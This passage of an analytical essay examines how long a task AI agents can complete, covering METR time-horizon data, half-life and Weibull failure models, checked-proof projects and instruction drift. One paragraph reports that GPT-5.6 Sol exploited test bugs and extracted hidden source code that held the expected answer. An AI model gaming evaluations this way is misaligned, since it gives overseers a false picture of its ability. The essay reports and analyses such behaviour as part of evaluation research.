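| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
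|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Horizons have grown since then. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update shows that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Yearly growth has therefore risen from a factor of about 3.3 to a factor of about 10.

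The trend in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

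Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

### The half-life model

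Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is p^T again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord suggested that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

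If the model is right, one measured horizon determines all the others. The longest task an agent can complete with success rate s is h · log₂(1/s), where h is its 50% horizon. This gives 0.32h for 80% and 0.0145h for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would have an 80% horizon of 7 hours and 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of 21 minutes.

METR's figures in the table do not fit a constant failure rate well. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but it is shorter than that for all three models. GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25, and Opus 4.6's would be almost four hours instead of a little over one. Given how well these agents do on long tasks, they do worse on shorter ones than a constant failure rate implies.

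Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull distribution, a standard way to describe failure rates that change with time. Written in terms of the half-life, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task gets longer when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the failure rate drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

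This has a large effect at the extremes. The next table shows how long a task can be at three success rates, assuming a 50% horizon of 24 hours.

| Success rate | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 h 44 min | 3 h 38 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 99% | 21 min | 75 seconds | 1 second |
| 10% | 80 h | 178 h | 616 h |

With the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. But the figure of one second for people is hardly believable, which is a reason not to trust the other 99% figures very far. Ord also concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long.

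### What a falling failure rate can and cannot show

METR's data compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and do not record when in a run the agent went wrong. They therefore do not establish that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, though this may happen, for instance if agents find and repair their early mistakes.

A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce the same pattern. If an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group, its average success rates are as follows.

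| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average | Constant rate fitted at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0% | 29% | 5% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than the constant rate predicts, because nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks come from the easier half. Errors clustered in Podstawski's graph experiments, so the success rate there also fell more slowly than p^T.

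There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon (90 minutes to 3 hours) and always failed on another third. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, six attempts would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right success rates.

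So a large share of failures is tied to particular tasks, much as o4-mini consistently failed at particular moves in Checkers Jumping. An accumulation of random slips therefore doesn't fully explain the failures. Compounding error could still contribute, because an agent could have a high rate of unrepaired errors on one task and a low rate on another of the same length.

Nguyen and Fithian also question whether task length should be measured in human minutes. They estimated each task's difficulty from all the AIs' results and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a 3-minute task 97% of the time and a 30-minute task 71% of the time. In METR's data, tasks of these two lengths are almost equally hard, so a task that takes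 a person ten times as long does not necessarily give an agent ten times as many chances to fail.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and it used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement. If a task listed as one hour really takes three, an agent's failures on it count against its record on short tasks. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6, the correction raised the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon in a Weibull fit from about 0.10 to 0.18, which is still well below 0.32. The correction is very uncertain, but errors in the human times probably cause some of the apparent decline in the failure rate.

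Failures on very easy tasks also affect the fitted time horizons. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

A rising failure rate would be more informative than a falling one. Mixing easy and hard tasks always pushes the measured rate down, so a rise must overcome that effect. A rise could mean that the agent loses track of a growing history or makes more errors after seeing its earlier ones, but it could also mean that long tasks contain harder steps. Replacing the agent's history with an error-free one, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-total task, would help to distinguish these explanations.

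### Weeks of work with a proof checker

Two projects in 2026 ran for far longer than METR's tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of agents directed by the company's staff wrote in 24 days. The human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages.

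In both cases the agents had to translate mathematics into a language in which a program can check every inference. A human proof already existed, but it left out many steps that the program requires. Axiom Math's agents also found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

An error therefore wastes time but cannot carry over into later proofs. Even if 90% of the agents' attempts at a lemma (an intermediate result) failed, a project with 1,000 lemmas would take only about 10,000 attempts.

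A checked lemma is also a good state to carry forward, because an agent that uses it on day 20 needs only its statement and can ignore the failed attempts that led to it. Many agents can therefore work in parallel, and none has to keep 24 days of history in its context. The project took 24 days, but the individual runs may have been much shorter.

The checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A reader can easily check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and each needs a correct definition. If one definition were wrong, the checker could accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

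The agents could also work for weeks on a plan that leads nowhere, and the checker would not flag it. People directed both projects, and the published proofs provided most of the plan, so the projects provide little evidence of how well agents choose a direction over several weeks. They also provide little evidence on whether a network with fixed weights can keep building on new concepts of its own, which sceptics doubt. Both projects are announced successes, and there is no count of similar projects that failed.

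### Work that no program can check

Results are less impressive when quality is a matter of judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

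Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Both weaknesses affect how well an agent can repair its errors. An agent that prefers its own output will accept many of its mistakes and may replace good material with something worse. However, the models also reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings, which would hurt them as much on a short task as on a long one. The test therefore does not separate the effect of task length from the effect of poor judgement.

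For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update found that progress on coding tasks was still exponential. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this difference, since it works best where a program can check the result and supply the reward.

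Models can be unreliable even in a single step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

If errors were independent, a single-try accuracy of 97% would fall to 86% when all five of five tries had to be correct. If the 86% score came from more than five tries, the errors would have to cluster on certain questions. Either way, compounding doesn't explain the drop, because no error on this exam feeds into a later question. The drop shows how much a single-try score can overstate the accuracy we can rely on in a long procedure. The exam doesn't give a fair estimate of an agent's step accuracy, because its questions were built from ones that some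 model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which coding agents seldom depend on.

### Drift over hundreds of turns

An agent can also fail by gradually losing track of what it was asked to do. Time horizons are a poor measure of this. An agent may forget an instruction not to touch certain files and still pass the tests at the end. If it fails them, the result doesn't show whether it went wrong at turn 5 or turn 500.

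In the direct measurements, Serval counted errors in a 400-message ledger task, and Lauffer and colleagues measured how far a student's history moves from the expert's. Neither experiment tested whether a goal or a standing instruction fades.

An instruction could fade in at least two ways. It may still be in the context but have less influence as thousands of newer tokens accumulate, or it may no longer be in the context at all. When an agent's context fills up, its software often replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes, and this summary becomes the carried state. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular instruction, the instruction survives 20 summaries 67% of the time. Later summaries cannot restore an instruction that an earlier one dropped, so the error is permanent, like a flipped bit in the copying example.

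An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give agents an instruction that doesn't affect the final result, such as recording every changed file in a log, and measure how often they comply at turns 50, 100 and 300. Some agents would see the instruction again every 20 turns. Others would have their history replaced by an equally long one in which the agent had always complied. If the reminder restored compliance, the instruction had faded or disappeared. If the clean history also restored it, the agent had probably been copying its own lapses. Reminders corrected the false count in Serval's ledger task, so they would probably help at least with simple facts.

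### Longer horizons and high reliability

The size of the improvement is the best argument that developers are overcoming compounding error. Under the half-life model, GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes corresponds to a 16% chance of failure per minute of human work, and Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to about 0.1%. Even if these figures are off by a factor of two or three, unrepaired errors have become far rarer. The METR paper attributes the improvement to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which fits the idea that repair is part of the reason.

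But Hamilton's analysis suggests that only the level of the failure rate has changed. The parameter k stayed close to 0.6 as models improved, while the failure rate shrank by the same factor at every task length. Similarly, when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's general ability without converting it into time, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling. The growth in horizons may therefore reflect general improvement in the models, with no special improvement in handling long tasks, which agents still fail more often than short ones.

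Some critics think that even the level of METR's time horizons is misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons from research work inside OpenAI and Google with what METR's trend would imply. Since METR has not measured all the models, he estimates their horizons from Epoch's benchmark index. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available in September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 9 minutes.

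The gap is too large to ignore, but as Naam discusses, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This makes the 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter, assuming a constant failure rate. If 20% are impossible, the horizon is zero, however good the agent is. METR removes such tasks from its suite as far as it can, but a company's daily work includes many of them. I expect this to explain some of the gap and messier work to explain much of the rest, with compounding error as only one contributor.

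Users who rely on an agent have reason to care whether its failures are random or tied to particular tasks. If GPT-5's failures on two-hour tasks were random, six attempts and a perfect checker would raise its success rate from 50% to 98%. With the pattern METR found, where a third of the tasks always fail, the same six attempts would reach only about 66%. Retries and votes cannot fix the tasks that always fail, but a user who learns which tasks an agent always completes can safely hand those over.

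Nobody yet knows how long a task today's agents can complete 99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of a given length, it would have to complete about 300 different tasks of that length without failing. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If even 1% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reliably pass.
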